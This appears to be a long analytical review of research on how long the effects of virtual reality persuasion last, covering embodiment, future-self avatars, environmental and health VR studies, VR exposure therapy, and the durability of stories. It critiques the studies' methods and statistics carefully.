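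There is little direct evidence on behavior. Hasler, Spanlang and Slater (2017), in *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias*, measured how much people unconsciously copy a conversation partner's gestures, which they usually do more with members of their own group. White participants in a Black virtual body copied a Black virtual partner more than a white one. Mimicry is a real behavior and hard to fake, but the study measured it while participants were still in the Black body, so the effect may have ended with the session.

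Openly stated attitudes didn't change in these studies either. In the 2020 experiment they hardly changed, averaging 86.2 before and 85.0 after on a scale that runs up to 95. The women already expressed so little prejudice that they had almost no room to improve. Campaigners presumably want to reach people with more hostile views, but such people are rare among students who volunteer for VR experiments.

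### How the one-week result has traveled

The 2020 team wrote that the reduction lasts at least a week, citing only the 2016 experiment for the duration. The Florida paper cites the same experiment for a change "lasting up to several weeks," although the experiment's last measurement came seven days after the final session.

The experiment found only that, among about 60 young white women in Barcelona, those who had worn a Black virtual body did better on one reaction-time test a week later than those who had worn a white one. This result justifies a larger trial that includes men and older people, with a test immediately after the experience and a second follow-up. It can't show how quickly the effect fades, because the difference was measured once, on day seven, and the effect could last a year or disappear by day ten.

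## Does everyday behavior change, and for how long?

How people perform on a reaction-time test may have little to do with how they treat others. Other researchers have tried to change behavior directly, using VR to encourage people to save money, waste less paper, eat less meat, smoke less or drive sober. Behavior is harder to measure than attitudes because most of it happens at home, in shops or on the road, long after participants have left the laboratory. Researchers therefore usually ask people what they did, and only a few have measured behavior directly.

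### From intention to action

Many of these studies begin by changing people's intentions. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* (Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues, 2024) summarizes meta-analyses of how often people act on their intentions. About half of the people who intend to take up a healthy behavior, such as exercising more or going to a cancer screening, don't follow through, which psychologists call the intention–behavior gap. Intentions account for about 30 percent of the variation in later behavior change.

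If intentions explain 30 percent of the variation in behavior, the correlation between the two is √0.30, or about 0.55. Pooling studies of VR, Canet and Marin-Garcia found that headset experiences raised intentions by 0.47 standard deviations on average. If intentions caused behavior as strongly as the correlation suggests, behavior should rise by roughly 0.55 × 0.47, or 0.26 standard deviations. Their average for actual behavior was 0.14. The correlation probably overstates the causal link, because habits and circumstances affect both intentions and behavior. Someone who already cycles to work, for example, is likely to intend to cycle and to do it. So even before any time has passed, a moderate effect on intentions should produce only a small effect on behavior.

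The desktop forest study shows a similar drop. Right after the experience, people who had grown a virtual tree had stronger intentions than people who had cut one down (d = 0.46) to do things such as buying recycled paper. A week later, Ahn and colleagues asked both groups how often they had done these things, and the difference was 0.23, which was not significant. Some of that drop may be the effect fading over the week rather than people failing to act on their intentions.

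### Meeting an older self

Saving, studying and quitting smoking all require a sacrifice now for a later benefit. One theory holds that people put such things off because they feel little connection to their future selves. Hershfield and colleagues (2011) tried to strengthen that connection by showing people digitally aged images of themselves or giving them an aged avatar in VR. These people put more money into a retirement account than people whose image had not been aged. But they made the choice right after the exposure, so the result doesn't show whether anyone would have saved more the following month.

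Van Gelder and colleagues applied the idea to crime. In one study, people who had seen aged images of themselves reported less delinquency. In another, convicted offenders met their future selves in VR and afterward engaged in less self-defeating behavior, meaning acts such as gambling or drug use that bring an immediate reward at a later cost.

Ganschow and colleagues tested whether the aged avatar does anything that ordinary imagination can't. Their participants were 90 students, all male because the software, originally developed for work with prisoners, could only create male avatars. Each student first wrote about something he would like to have accomplished in ten years. He then used a technique from psychotherapy to interview the future self who had accomplished it. For each of ten questions, he sat across from an empty chair and recorded himself reading the question aloud, then changed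 chairs, listened to the recording and answered as his future self.

One group did this in an ordinary room, and a second did it in a virtual copy of the room, also with an empty chair. The third group, also in VR, saw an avatar with their own face aged by ten years and answered from inside its body. At the end, all the students chose one behavior to start within the next week that would help them become this future self. A week later, they reported in an online questionnaire whether they had started it and whether they meant to continue.

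In the ordinary room, 78 percent had, compared with 68 percent in the virtual room with the empty chair and 76 percent with the aged avatar. The design isolates the effects of the headset and the avatar unusually well, and neither had a detectable effect. But because the groups were small, the difference between the avatar and the ordinary room has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the avatar could still be considerably better or worse than imagination.

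Ganschow and colleagues also point out that 73 percent of all the students followed through, compared with the roughly half expected from meta-analyses. This comparison is weak evidence for the exercise, because no group skipped it and because the students chose behaviors they could start within days, which is easier than going to a cancer screening. The researchers had planned to count students as not having started if they couldn't correctly name the behavior they had chosen. Fifteen of the 66 who said they had followed through named a different one, but the researchers counted them anyway because the students had considered those behaviors in the laboratory. Under the original rule, the share who followed through falls to 57 percent, close to the usual half.

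Students who felt more connected to their future self after the exercise were more likely to follow through, but those who felt more similar to their future self were less likely to. Ganschow and colleagues suggest that people act when they care about their future self and also see how far they still have to go. That is plausible, but the two answers overlapped a lot, and the researchers had expected them to measure the same thing. Including both in one analysis of 90 people makes the estimate for each unstable, so the opposite signs may not reappear in a new sample.

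### Three weeks with a future self, then six months without

A later trial ran much longer and had a proper control group. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, van Gelder and three co-authors (2026) recruited 321 first-year students in the Netherlands, 89 percent of them women and nearly all studying education or psychology. They chose this group because people may be more open to change when their lives are already changing.

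As students signed up, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups of 107. All the students then came to the laboratory, where a researcher helped them set one goal each for the year, the month and the first week. The control group kept setting weekly goals but got no further help.

The second group got a phone app that turned a selfie into a 3D head that looked ten years older. The app asked students to spend about five minutes a day for three weeks answering questions from a chatbot. About every other day, it sent a notification from the future self, and the student touched the future self's virtual finger on the screen to start the exchange.

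The third group had three VR sessions of about half an hour, a week apart. Students sat at a table across from their older avatar, read out questions and pulled a lever on a time machine. They then switched to the older body, heard their own voice ask the questions and answered them. Both programs first made the future self more vivid, then had it give advice, and ended with work on goals. The last part taught a standard remedy for the gap between intentions and behavior, in which people name an obstacle they expect and plan how to respond to it.

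Van Gelder and colleagues measured three aspects of how strongly students identified with their future self: vividness (how clearly they could picture that person), connectedness (how much they felt the two selves overlapped) and valence (how good they felt when thinking about their future). The table shows how much more each group gained than the control group during the three weeks, and how much of that lead was left six months later. The researchers report the rise and the later fall separately, and the amount left is the sum of the two.

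| | App, after 3 weeks | App, 6 months later | VR, after 3 weeks | VR, 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Connectedness | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Valence | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Future orientation | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.07 |

The researchers describe the decline in vividness and connectedness as small, but only 16 to 34 percent of the gain remained. By six months, 88 of the 321 students no longer answered. With the rest, the margin of error for a gap is roughly 0.3, so the remaining gap of 0.1 could easily be zero. Valence kept more of its gain, 61 percent for the app and 70 percent for VR, but it was measured with a single question.

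The shape of the decline is unknown. The students also answered a survey at three months, which could have shown whether the effect dropped early and then leveled off, but the statistical model fits a straight line from the end of the program to the last survey.

Future orientation, the habit of thinking and planning ahead, barely changed in either program group. The early advantage in the last row arose because the control group's scores fell during the three weeks, and it disappeared when those scores recovered.

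### What the students did

The only large effect on behavior was on weekly goals. The VR group's ratings rose by d = 0.88 compared with the control group's. Students rated how often they had thought about their goals, how hard they had worked and whether they had succeeded. The app had no such effect. The researchers warn that the headset may not have caused the increase, because a researcher helped each VR student set the next weekly goal at the start of every session, while students in the other two groups set theirs alone.

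The timing of the effect fits the idea that regular meetings with someone who asks about the goal made the difference. Every student set the first weekly goal with a researcher's help, and the groups reported equal success with it. The gap opened over the following two weeks, when only the VR group still had help. However, the VR sessions also began after the first goal, so the headset could also have contributed to the gap.

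Other behavior did not change. Neither program helped students reach their monthly goal. Neither reduced self-defeating behavior, which students reported from a list of 15 items such as missing classes, and a reduction of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation looks unlikely. Average grades at the end of the year did not differ either. Grades came from university records and were the only outcome in the trial that was not self-reported.

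The program's failure to improve grades is not decisive, because a few hours spent on one's future self is a small influence on a year of study. But the students chose their monthly goals themselves, the deadline came soon after the program ended, and the program had taught them how to get past obstacles. If identifying more strongly with the future self leads to action, it should have helped them meet those goals.

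The trial with students found no drop in self-defeating behavior, while the earlier study of convicted offenders did. Students may have less of this behavior to give up, and the researchers suspect that the students in this trial already thought about the future more than most people. The drop among offenders could also have been partly chance, or partly participants giving the answers they thought were expected. A trial of the same program with offenders, using a control group and official records, would be more informative than another trial with students.

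The app did about as well as VR on identification with the future self. Its users opened it on 14 days on average and spent about 78 minutes on it in all, compared with about 90 minutes for someone who attended every VR session. The share of app users who checked in every day fell from 41 percent in the first week to 17 percent in the third, while nearly everyone in the VR group came to all three sessions. An app can stay on the phone after a program ends, though, so it could repeat the experience cheaply. The researchers suggest this as a way to keep the gains from fading, but they didn't test it.

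### Paper, food and carbon

The virtual tree-cutting experiments are the best-known attempt to change environmental behavior. Ahn and colleagues claim in their abstract that the increase in pro-environmental behavior lasts up to a week, but the only evidence for this is self-reports. They attribute the increase to a stronger belief that one's own actions affect the environment. People who hold that belief may do more for the environment, but they may also remember and report more of what they do.

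The desktop study by the same first author is the closest thing to a replication. It again found lower napkin use, but its comparison group was given no virtual experience, while the earlier study's comparison group read a text, so it doesn't confirm the same claim. Its one-week follow-up had only self-reports and no untreated group, so it can't show that either kind of virtual experience changed people's behavior.

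In a preregistered trial in Denmark, psychology students spent about 15 minutes in a simulation about food. They chose their usual meals in a virtual shop, traveled 30 years ahead to a national park and watched it decline because of emissions from diets like theirs. A park ranger explained which foods do the most damage. The students then chose again, and the more their choices had improved, the more the park recovered. A control group got nothing until the study was over. All the students filled in a questionnaire about what they had eaten, one week before and one week after.

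Among the 90 students who finished the study, the carbon footprint of the VR group's diet fell by about 22 kilograms of CO2 more than the control group's (d = 0.4). That effect is more than four times the average of 0.09 that Nisa and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of programs to encourage climate-friendly behavior at home. About a quarter of each group dropped out, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

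One reason for caution is that the researchers assigned nine whole seminar groups, four to VR and five to the control condition, but analyzed the students as if each had been assigned separately. Students in the same class talk to each other about the study. Even a correlation of 0.05 among classmates' results would widen the margin of error by about 20 percent. The 95 percent interval would then run from a cut of 49 kilograms to an increase of 4, instead of from a cut of 44 to a cut of 0.3.

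Second, the ranger had taught the VR group which foods count as harmful, and this group then reported what it had eaten. The students still knew more than the control group a week later. Their belief that changing their diet would help had risen right after the session, but a week later it was no longer measurably higher than the control group's. Their intentions never differed from the control group's, so their reported eating changed without a change in intentions, the reverse of the usual intention–behavior gap. The intention questions may have been too demanding, since one asked about giving up meat completely. But the mismatch could also mean that the students overstated how much their eating had changed.

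The supermarket study by Meijers and colleagues has a similar weakness. Pop-up messages about the impact of products on a virtual shelf changed what people bought in VR. The last measurement came one or two weeks later (published accounts differ) and relied on shoppers' own reports. The effect was also indirect. The messages strengthened people's belief that their choices matter, and people with a stronger belief reported greener shopping. Such an indirect effect can appear even when the two groups shop alike on average.

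In *Embodied time travel in VR*, a study with a longer follow-up, Pi, Pan and colleagues showed 41 people in London how climate change might affect one family over three generations. Half experienced the story in the bodies of a child, a teenager and then a parent, while the others watched as invisible observers. In the last scene, set 50 years ahead, mass protests had forced governments to act. Participants filled in the carbon footprint calculator of the conservation charity WWF before the session and again two and six weeks later. Pi and colleagues report an effect on the scores even after six weeks, which was similar in both groups.

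The paper describes the study as exploratory, and every participant experienced the VR scene, so the change could come from filling in the same calculator three times or from the season. The calculator also estimates emissions for a whole year from things like heating and travel, much of which people can't change within weeks. The answers about political action are even harder to compare because the questions covered different periods. Before the session, people reported what they had done in the past year. Afterwards they reported what they planned for the next year, and at the end what they had done in the past six weeks.

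Ahn, Bostick and colleagues also studied embodiment, in three experiments where a total of 228 people either took on the body of an animal in VR or watched the experience on video. The VR users felt more connected with nature, which made them feel more involved with it, and that involvement lasted a week. The effects were small to moderate, and they were on feelings rather than behavior.

### When researchers counted something

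An experiment in the Netherlands compared three media and then measured participants' behavior. All 277 participants read two articles, one on how to fight climate change and one on how it fuels wildfires. One group only read the articles, another also saw a film of a forest fire on a screen, and the third saw the same film around them in a headset. Afterwards, they decided how much of a possible €30 prize they would give to an environmental charity. As participants left, the experimenter offered them a choice of leftover chocolate bars, vegan or not.

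The headset gave people a stronger sense of being in the forest than the flat film did (5.05 versus 4.48 on a seven-point scale), and both films frightened people more than the articles alone. But the groups didn't differ significantly in their intentions to eat less meat or dairy, their donations or their choice of chocolate. Nearly everyone already considered climate change a grave risk at the start (every group averaged above 6.25 out of 7), which left little room for persuasion. Still, the donations and chocolate choices were observed behavior, and people made them minutes after the experience, when any effect of fear should be near its peak.

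The Brazilian field experiment *Virtual reality is only mildly effective in improving forest conservation behaviors* tested a less committed audience, 617 passers-by at a shopping mall. Researchers showed them a film about the Amazon in a headset or on a flat device, or interviewed them before they saw any film. Both versions of the film made people more likely to contribute to a humanitarian campaign and to leave their contact details than those who had seen nothing. The headset's only advantage over the flat film was greater online engagement three months later, which is one of the few signs of a delayed benefit from immersion in any study of behavior.

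### Smoking, soft drinks and driving

Health researchers have tested many VR programs but rarely followed participants for long. *Immersive Virtual Reality for Health Promotion and Primary Prevention in Psychology* covers 51 studies with 4,647 participants, about 91 per study. The average session lasted under 13 minutes. Many studies were pilots testing whether people like a program and can use it, though the review gives their share as 63 percent in one place and 37 percent in another. Many had no control group, and many had a short follow-up or none.

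One of the pilots followed people for a month. Borrelli and colleagues showed 23 adult smokers a five-minute video in a cardboard viewer while they had their teeth cleaned. Smokers who felt ready to quit saw one version, and those who didn't saw another. The smokers used less tobacco over the following month, and both they and the dental staff accepted the program. But every smoker got a video, so the dental visit, or knowing that a researcher would ask about their smoking, may have caused some or all of the drop.

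Other health studies measured only intentions. In a study by Ahn, 73 students received a pamphlet about sugary drinks, and some of them also spent two minutes in VR. The VR group had stronger intentions to cut down, and the difference remained at a later follow-up. In another study, people played a VR game in which they fought the spread of flu by sending out immune cells by hand. The game raised vaccination intentions more than a video or a pamphlet did. Given the size of the intention–behavior gap, neither result is good evidence that people drank less soda or got vaccinated.

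The review's most useful finding is that VR programs did better when people practiced a behavior in the headset. Programs that only delivered information often did no better than a flat screen. Teenagers who rehearsed how to handle risky situations in VR, for example by buying condoms, learned more than teenagers who role-played them in person, which fits the idea that practice strengthens self-efficacy. Many people enjoyed exercise more in VR, but they did not always exercise harder, and motion sickness canceled out the benefit for some users.

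Vankov and colleagues' simulation of drug-impaired driving had the longest follow-up of any safety message, and it had no effect over three months. But this result came from a questionnaire, and people have good reason to hide such driving, so it is weaker evidence than a null result from police or insurance records would be.

### How long the follow-ups last

The table below orders studies by when they last measured behavior, and adds the letters to friends that Herrera and colleagues collected from people who had experienced virtual homelessness. Most of the positive results measured a week or more later rely on participants' own reports. University grades and the letters don't, and they showed no effect. Longer follow-ups tend to find less, but some come from larger studies with better comparison groups, so time isn't the only difference between the top and bottom of the table. With the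 possible exception of the Amazon film, none of these studies counted the same act on the day and again weeks later, so we can't calculate a persistence ratio for observed behavior from them.

| Experience and number of people | Last measurement | Conduct measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire film (277) | Same day | Donation and choice of chocolate, observed | Headset no better than flat film or articles |
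| Virtual tree on a desktop (114) | Same day | Napkins used, observed | About 25% fewer than with no virtual experience |
| Virtual tree-cutting | 1 week | Environmental behavior, self-reported | More than after text or video |
| Food and climate simulation (90) | 1 week | Carbon footprint of diet, self-reported | Lower than with no program (d = 0.4) |
| Interview with an aged avatar (90) | 1 week | Starting a chosen behavior, self-reported | No better than imagination |
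| Video for smokers at the dentist (23) | 1 month | Tobacco use | Lower than before, with no untreated group |
| Climate change over three generations (41) | 6 weeks | Carbon footprint, self-reported | Effect in both VR groups, with no untreated group |
| Virtual homelessness (117) | 8 weeks | Letter to a friend, collected by researchers | No difference from a written story |
| Drug-impaired driving | 3 months | Impaired driving, self-reported | No effect |
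| Amazon film (617) | 3 months | Engagement with conservation content online | Higher after the headset than after the flat film |
| Future-self program (321) | 6 months | Self-defeating behavior, self-reported, and grades from university records | No effect from app or VR |

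## Why do the gains from virtual reality therapy last?

Few of the programs that tried to change everyday behavior had a lasting effect on anything researchers observed directly. VR therapy has a better record. Patients with a diagnosed fear of flying have flown months after treatment, and some people treated for social anxiety no longer had the disorder six years later. This is the best evidence that an immersive experience can change what people do for months or years, but it comes from people who sought help and practiced for weeks.

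### How exposure therapy works

Most VR treatment for anxiety is a form of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear step by step. People with a phobia usually avoid the feared situation or leave it early. The relief rewards them for leaving, and they never find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

The therapist and patient rank the situations the patient fears from easiest to hardest, perhaps from sitting in a parked plane to flying through turbulence. The patient starts with an easy one and stays in it while the fear rises. Either the disaster they expected doesn't happen, or they panic and the panic passes, and they move up a step. With VR, the therapist can repeat a takeoff several times in an hour. Patients then practice in real life.

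*Evidence on Virtual Reality–Based Therapies for Psychiatric Disorders* (Dellazizzo, Potvin and colleagues, 2020), a review of meta-analyses, describes two theories of why the therapy works. Both hold that patients learn corrective information about what they fear. In emotional processing theory, the new information changes the fear itself. In the inhibitory learning model, the old association remains and a new one competes with it, so the fear can return after a long gap or in an unfamiliar setting. If the second theory is right, gains will last longer when patients keep practicing in different places.

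Rothbaum, Hodges and colleagues followed these steps in *A controlled study of virtual reality exposure therapy* (2000), with 49 patients who were afraid of flying. Treated patients had eight sessions over six weeks. They learned to manage anxiety in the first four, and spent the other four in a virtual airplane or a real one at the airport. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on a commercial flight. Both treated groups did better than patients on a waiting list, and VR worked as well as the real airplane. *Virtual reality exposure was as effective as standard exposure*, a short appraisal of the study, notes that the trial was not blinded.

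### Who could fly three months later

*The treatment of fear of flying* (Wiederhold, Jang and colleagues, 2002) reports a much larger gap between treatments. Thirty patients had eight weekly sessions. Ten imagined flying, ten used VR, and ten used VR with feedback on their own physiological signals. Three months after treatment, one patient who had imagined flying said they could fly without medication or alcohol, compared with eight who had used VR alone and all ten who had used VR with feedback.

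With so few patients, the 90 percent success rate for VR is consistent with a true rate of about 68 to 99 percent, and the 10 percent rate for imagined flights with a true rate of up to 45 percent. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But imagined exposure did unusually badly in this trial. *The effectiveness of virtual reality based interventions* (Fodor, Coteț and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 39 trials, pooled six comparisons between VR and imagined exposure and found no significant difference in anxiety at the end of treatment, though imagined exposure did slightly better (by 0.16 standard deviations). Brenda Wiederhold, the first author of the VR trial, also ran a clinic that treats patients with VR, according to Psychiatric News' *Virtual Reality Treatment Combats Phobias, PTSD*.

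*Three-Year Follow-Up for Virtual Reality Exposure for Fear of Flying* (Wiederhold and Wiederhold, 2003) extended the follow-up to three years. A patient who can fly may take many flights in that time, and each one is another session of exposure. The three-year result therefore reflects both the therapy and the practice it made possible.

Pooled results for fear of flying are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Dellazizzo and colleagues report that VR's advantage over other kinds of exposure grew from an effect size of 0.12 right after treatment to 0.70 at follow-up, while its advantage over inactive control groups shrank from 1.35 to 0.58. The follow-up results varied widely and showed signs of publication bias, and the trials with follow-ups may not be typical of the rest.

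Lindner, Dafgård and colleagues (2021), in *Is Continued Improvement After Automated Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Spider Phobia*, tested their "lowered threshold hypothesis", that VR makes it easier for patients to start facing real spiders and that this practice produces the later gains. The results partly supported it. Patients whose symptoms fell more during treatment went on to face real spiders more often, and those who did so improved further. But the link held only for self-reported symptoms, not for how patients behaved near a spider, and it disappeared after three months.

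### Social anxiety after six years

For social anxiety, Dellazizzo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kampmann and colleagues in which the effect was 1.09 at the end of treatment, 0.93 at follow-ups within five months and 1.20 at later ones. These figures seem to compare patients' scores with their scores before treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. Only three trials contributed to the 1.09 figure. The rise from 0.93 to 1.20 may simply reflect which trials followed patients for longer.

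Reviews disagree about whether VR remains as effective as real-life exposure over time. According to *Tips for Effective Implementation of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy in Phobias*, Horigome and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 703 participants and found that VR was as effective as real exposure at first but less effective later. In *VR may help manage anxiety symptoms*, Abella (2025) describes a newer meta-analysis of 17 randomized trials with 943 participants, which found VR as effective as other treatments both right after therapy and at follow-up.

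Anderson, Edwards and Goodnight (2016), in *Virtual Reality and Exposure Group Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*, followed up with people about six years after they had finished eight sessions of either VR exposure or group therapy. Of the 65 people they hoped to include, 28 took part. Of the 24 who had a diagnostic interview, 13 (54 percent) no longer met the criteria for the disorder.

The patients also gave speeches, and those treated with VR spoke for an average of 276 seconds before therapy, 282 right after it and 383 six years later. Their peak anxiety was 7.7 out of 10 at both the first and last speeches, so they seem to have learned to keep talking while afraid. But only nine patients across both treatments had complete speech data, far too few to establish a pattern.

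The study also had no untreated group, because everyone on the original waiting list got treatment after eight weeks. Comparison with an untreated group would best show how long the gains last, but studies in this field usually lose that group within months because withholding an effective therapy for years would be unethical.

### What the large averages leave out

The best-known summary figure for VR therapy, from Fodor and colleagues, is an advantage of g = 0.79 over control groups for anxiety, measured at the end of treatment. This figure can't show that the gains last, and only two of the trials that compared VR with a control group reported anxiety at a later follow-up.

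The overall figure is probably too high even for the end of treatment. Two thirds of these trials compared VR with a waiting list, which can inflate an effect, perhaps because people waiting for treatment put off trying to cope on their own. VR's advantage was 0.90 over waiting lists and 0.63 over placebo, relaxation or usual care, although the gap between these two figures could be due to chance. A correction for missing studies lowered the overall figure to 0.62. In 27 of the 39 trials, the developers of the VR program were among the authors, and only four trials had a low risk of bias on all four criteria that Fodor's team checked.

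Chang, Arifin and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder*, limited their meta-analysis to randomized trials with diagnosed patients, covering 1,649 people in 26 trials. VR reduced phobia symptoms by 0.98 and anxiety by 0.61 compared with the control groups. Some trials followed patients for up to a year, but the researchers pooled the measurement closest to the end of treatment, so this newer, larger analysis doesn't measure how long the gains last either.

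In four trials that measured behavior, patients treated with VR came closer to what they feared, such as a live spider, than control groups did, with an effect size of 0.62. The interval runs from 0.11 to 1.12, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large. According to *Behavioral Monitoring of Sexual Offenders Against Children in Virtual Risk Situations*, an earlier meta-analysis of 14 trials by Morina and colleagues found that patients treated with VR for a phobia did better on real-life tests than they had before treatment and better than people on waiting lists. They did about as well as patients who had practiced in real situations. This is stronger evidence that effects carry over to real life than any of the persuasion studies provide.

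### Back pain and the sham headset

Two trials of a VR program for chronic low back pain avoided the waiting-list problem by giving the control group the same headset. Patients did one session of 2 to 16 minutes at home each day for 56 days. The program taught breathing exercises, ways of managing thoughts and emotions, and facts about pain. The control group watched two-dimensional nature films with music, and patients didn't know which version they had.

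| Trial | Time since treatment | Advantage over the sham program |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 3 months | 0.56 to 0.88, depending on the measure |
| First trial | 6 months | 0.44 to 0.54, depending on the measure |
| First trial | 24 months | 0.28 for pain intensity, 0.54 for interference with daily life |
| Second trial | 12 months | 0.23 for pain intensity, 0.22 for interference with daily life |

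The first trial, with 188 participants, is reported in *Three-month follow-up results of a double-blind, randomized placebo-controlled trial* (2021), *Durability of the Treatment Effects* (Garcia, Birckhead and colleagues, 2022) and *Durable chronic low back pain reductions up to 24 months after treatment* (Maddox, Sparks and colleagues, 2023). VR's advantage over the sham treatment in pain intensity at two years was at most about two thirds of its size at six months. The two-year survey reached 81 percent of the VR patients who had finished treatment but only 70 percent of the sham patients, so uneven dropout may have distorted the comparison.

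*Twelve-month results for a randomized sham-controlled effectiveness trial* (Maddox, Oldstone and colleagues, 2024) describes the second trial, which had 1,093 participants with more severe pain and a wider range of backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the VR group's pain had fallen by 2.0 points at the end of treatment and was still 1.7 points lower a year later, a persistence ratio of 85 percent. But the sham group, which had only watched nature films, also had 1.2 points less pain after a year, about 70 percent of the VR group's lasting gain. Expectation, distraction and the natural ups and downs of pain could all have contributed.

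AppliedVR, the company that makes the program, sponsored the research and employs many of the authors. Patients rated their own outcomes. Unlike the real program, the sham program was flat and taught no skills, so the trials can't show whether immersion made any difference.

The company's researchers suggest that the gains last because patients use the skills in daily life. In the second trial, some patients could keep the headset for another 56 sessions but completed only 11 on average. This supports the researchers' explanation, because continued use of the headset is unlikely to be why the gains lasted a year.

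### The method or the medium?

VR's advantage disappears when researchers compare it with another established therapy. Across 29 trials, Fodor and colleagues found a difference in anxiety of −0.02 at the end of treatment (interval −0.14 to 0.10). In the 15 trials with a follow-up, the difference was −0.07 (interval −0.28 to 0.13). VR could be somewhat worse than other therapies in the long run, but it is unlikely to be much better on average.

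The results for particular phobias mostly agree. In two trials on fear of spiders, VR was slightly but not significantly behind other treatments, both at first and later. Dellazizzo and colleagues wrote in their summary that VR was superior for spiders, but their own figures contradict this. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, a systematic review, found VR comparable to real exposure in six trials on flying. In another trial, 60 people with a flying phobia received VR, computer-aided exposure with a therapist's help, or computer-aided exposure alone. All three groups were less afraid afterwards and a year later.

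Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. *Effectiveness of virtual reality therapy in the treatment of anxiety disorders* reports that VR beat "conventional interventions" by 0.95 across 33 studies. But "conventional interventions" can include usual care as well as exposure therapy, and an advantage this large over exposure therapy would contradict the other meta-analyses.

The lasting change most likely comes from the therapeutic method, and VR is one way of delivering it. *Ask the Expert*, a psychiatry column, accordingly recommends VR exposure as one component of a comprehensive treatment. VR can still have practical advantages. A virtual flight costs less than a real one, and in four of the trials that Chang and colleagues pooled, an automated program treated patients without a therapist.

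The gains from VR therapy don't always last. *Do virtual reality-based therapies affect symptomatology and psychosocial functioning*, a meta-analysis on schizophrenia and related disorders, found no significant effect on any outcome after 12 months, though only three or four trials contributed to each result. A trial of job training for people with these disorders had a more hopeful result. In the trial, described in *Feasibility and Efficacy of Virtual Reality Interventions to Improve Psychosocial Functioning* (Schroeder, Bogie and colleagues, 2022), 21 people rehearsed job interviews with a virtual interviewer. Six months later, they had better odds of having received a job offer than 11 people who had their usual care.

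### Could an unwanted influence last as long?

Unlike a campaign's audience, therapy patients want to change, come back for more sessions, practice the behavior they hope to change, and benefit from the change in everyday life. The trials didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each one matters.

People by definition do not want the effects of an unwanted influence, so they lack a patient's motivation to change. But they may want the activity that produces those effects. Someone might open a game every evening for the company of its characters and gradually adopt their opinions. A pleasant activity also takes less motivation than exposure therapy, which is unpleasant.

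Repetition is easier to copy. The back pain program took at most 15 hours, which someone who spends half an hour a day with an AI companion reaches in a month. But people must want to return, and in the future-self trial, daily use of the app fell by more than half within three weeks. Long sessions may also substitute for frequent ones, since some spider phobia treatments consist of a single three-hour session in which patients can approach the spider repeatedly.

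How easily users can practice the target behavior depends on what the persuader wants them to do. People can buy things, share posts or reveal personal information on the same device that delivers the persuasion, so the behavior doesn't have to carry over to a new setting. Other behaviors, such as wasting less paper at home, are harder to rehearse on a screen or in a headset.

AI systems can already guide this kind of practice. Chang, Che and Zhang (2026), in *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice*, had 120 people give speeches to virtual judges. Half got personal advice from a language model based on their words and eye contact, and the rest got generic feedback. Those who got personal advice reported less anxiety a week and a month later, without further coaching. Both follow-ups took place in the same virtual room, so the study doesn't show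 that they were calmer in front of real people.

Rewards in daily life are probably the hardest condition for a persuader to arrange. A patient who is able to fly again can take holidays and visit family, but a person who adopts a stranger's political opinion may gain nothing from it, or may get into arguments over it. Some influences do bring rewards. Friends who share an opinion may welcome the convert, and a new spending habit can be enjoyable enough to continue.

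Exposure could be used to remove a fear that people ought to keep. It works for phobias because patients overestimate the danger. Someone who drove drunk in a simulator a dozen times without crashing might also become less afraid, and because most real drunk drives end without a crash, experience would seem to confirm that driving drunk is safe. The therapy trials didn't test this, since they treated fears that patients wanted to lose, but the same learning process could apply.

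## How long do the effects of stories, games, conversations and chatbots last?

Therapy patients want to change, so they are a poor guide to how long an influence lasts in people who didn't ask for it. Stories, games, doorstep conversations and chatbots are a closer match for immersive persuasion. Researchers have tested all of these on ordinary people, often with a single exposure, and questioned them again weeks or months later. The results give a baseline for judging how long immersive persuasion lasts. If a text chat keeps 40 percent of its effect for a month, a headset scene that also keeps 40 percent is no more lasting than a text chat.

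### Do stories gain force with time?

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled roughly 40 studies for each outcome. Exposure to a story correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that match its message and at 0.19 with matching attitudes, equivalent to d values of 0.35 and 0.39. These effects are close to the same-day averages for VR, but they don't show how long the influence lasts.

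*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found only 14 experiments, nearly all about health, that questioned people both right after the message and later. Each compared a single story with a message that gave reasons and evidence without a story. The stories were more persuasive by d = 0.14 right afterwards and by d = 0.16 at the follow-ups, which took place 1 to 180 days later (62 on average). In the four studies that measured later behavior, the stories had a larger effect, by d = 0.15.

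Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories persists and that the effects of both kinds of message probably erode together. But if both lost 60 percent of their effect, the gap between them would also shrink by 60 percent. A constant gap means either that neither effect faded or that both shrank by the same absolute amount. Comparisons with a group that got no message could have shown which happened, but the meta-analysis excluded them.

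Their own analysis of timing also gives reason to doubt that the gap is constant. The advantage of stories was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 for each extra day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 62 days it adds up to 0.12, most of the advantage. If that rate held, the advantage would disappear after four to six months. This timing is very uncertain because the estimate compares different studies rather than the same people over time.

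Some psychologists expect the effects of stories to grow over time. A delayed rise in a message's influence is called the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people discount a message at first, perhaps because they distrust its source, but forget the reason for their doubt sooner than the content. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found such a rise mainly when the arguments were strong and people learned of the reason for doubt after the message.

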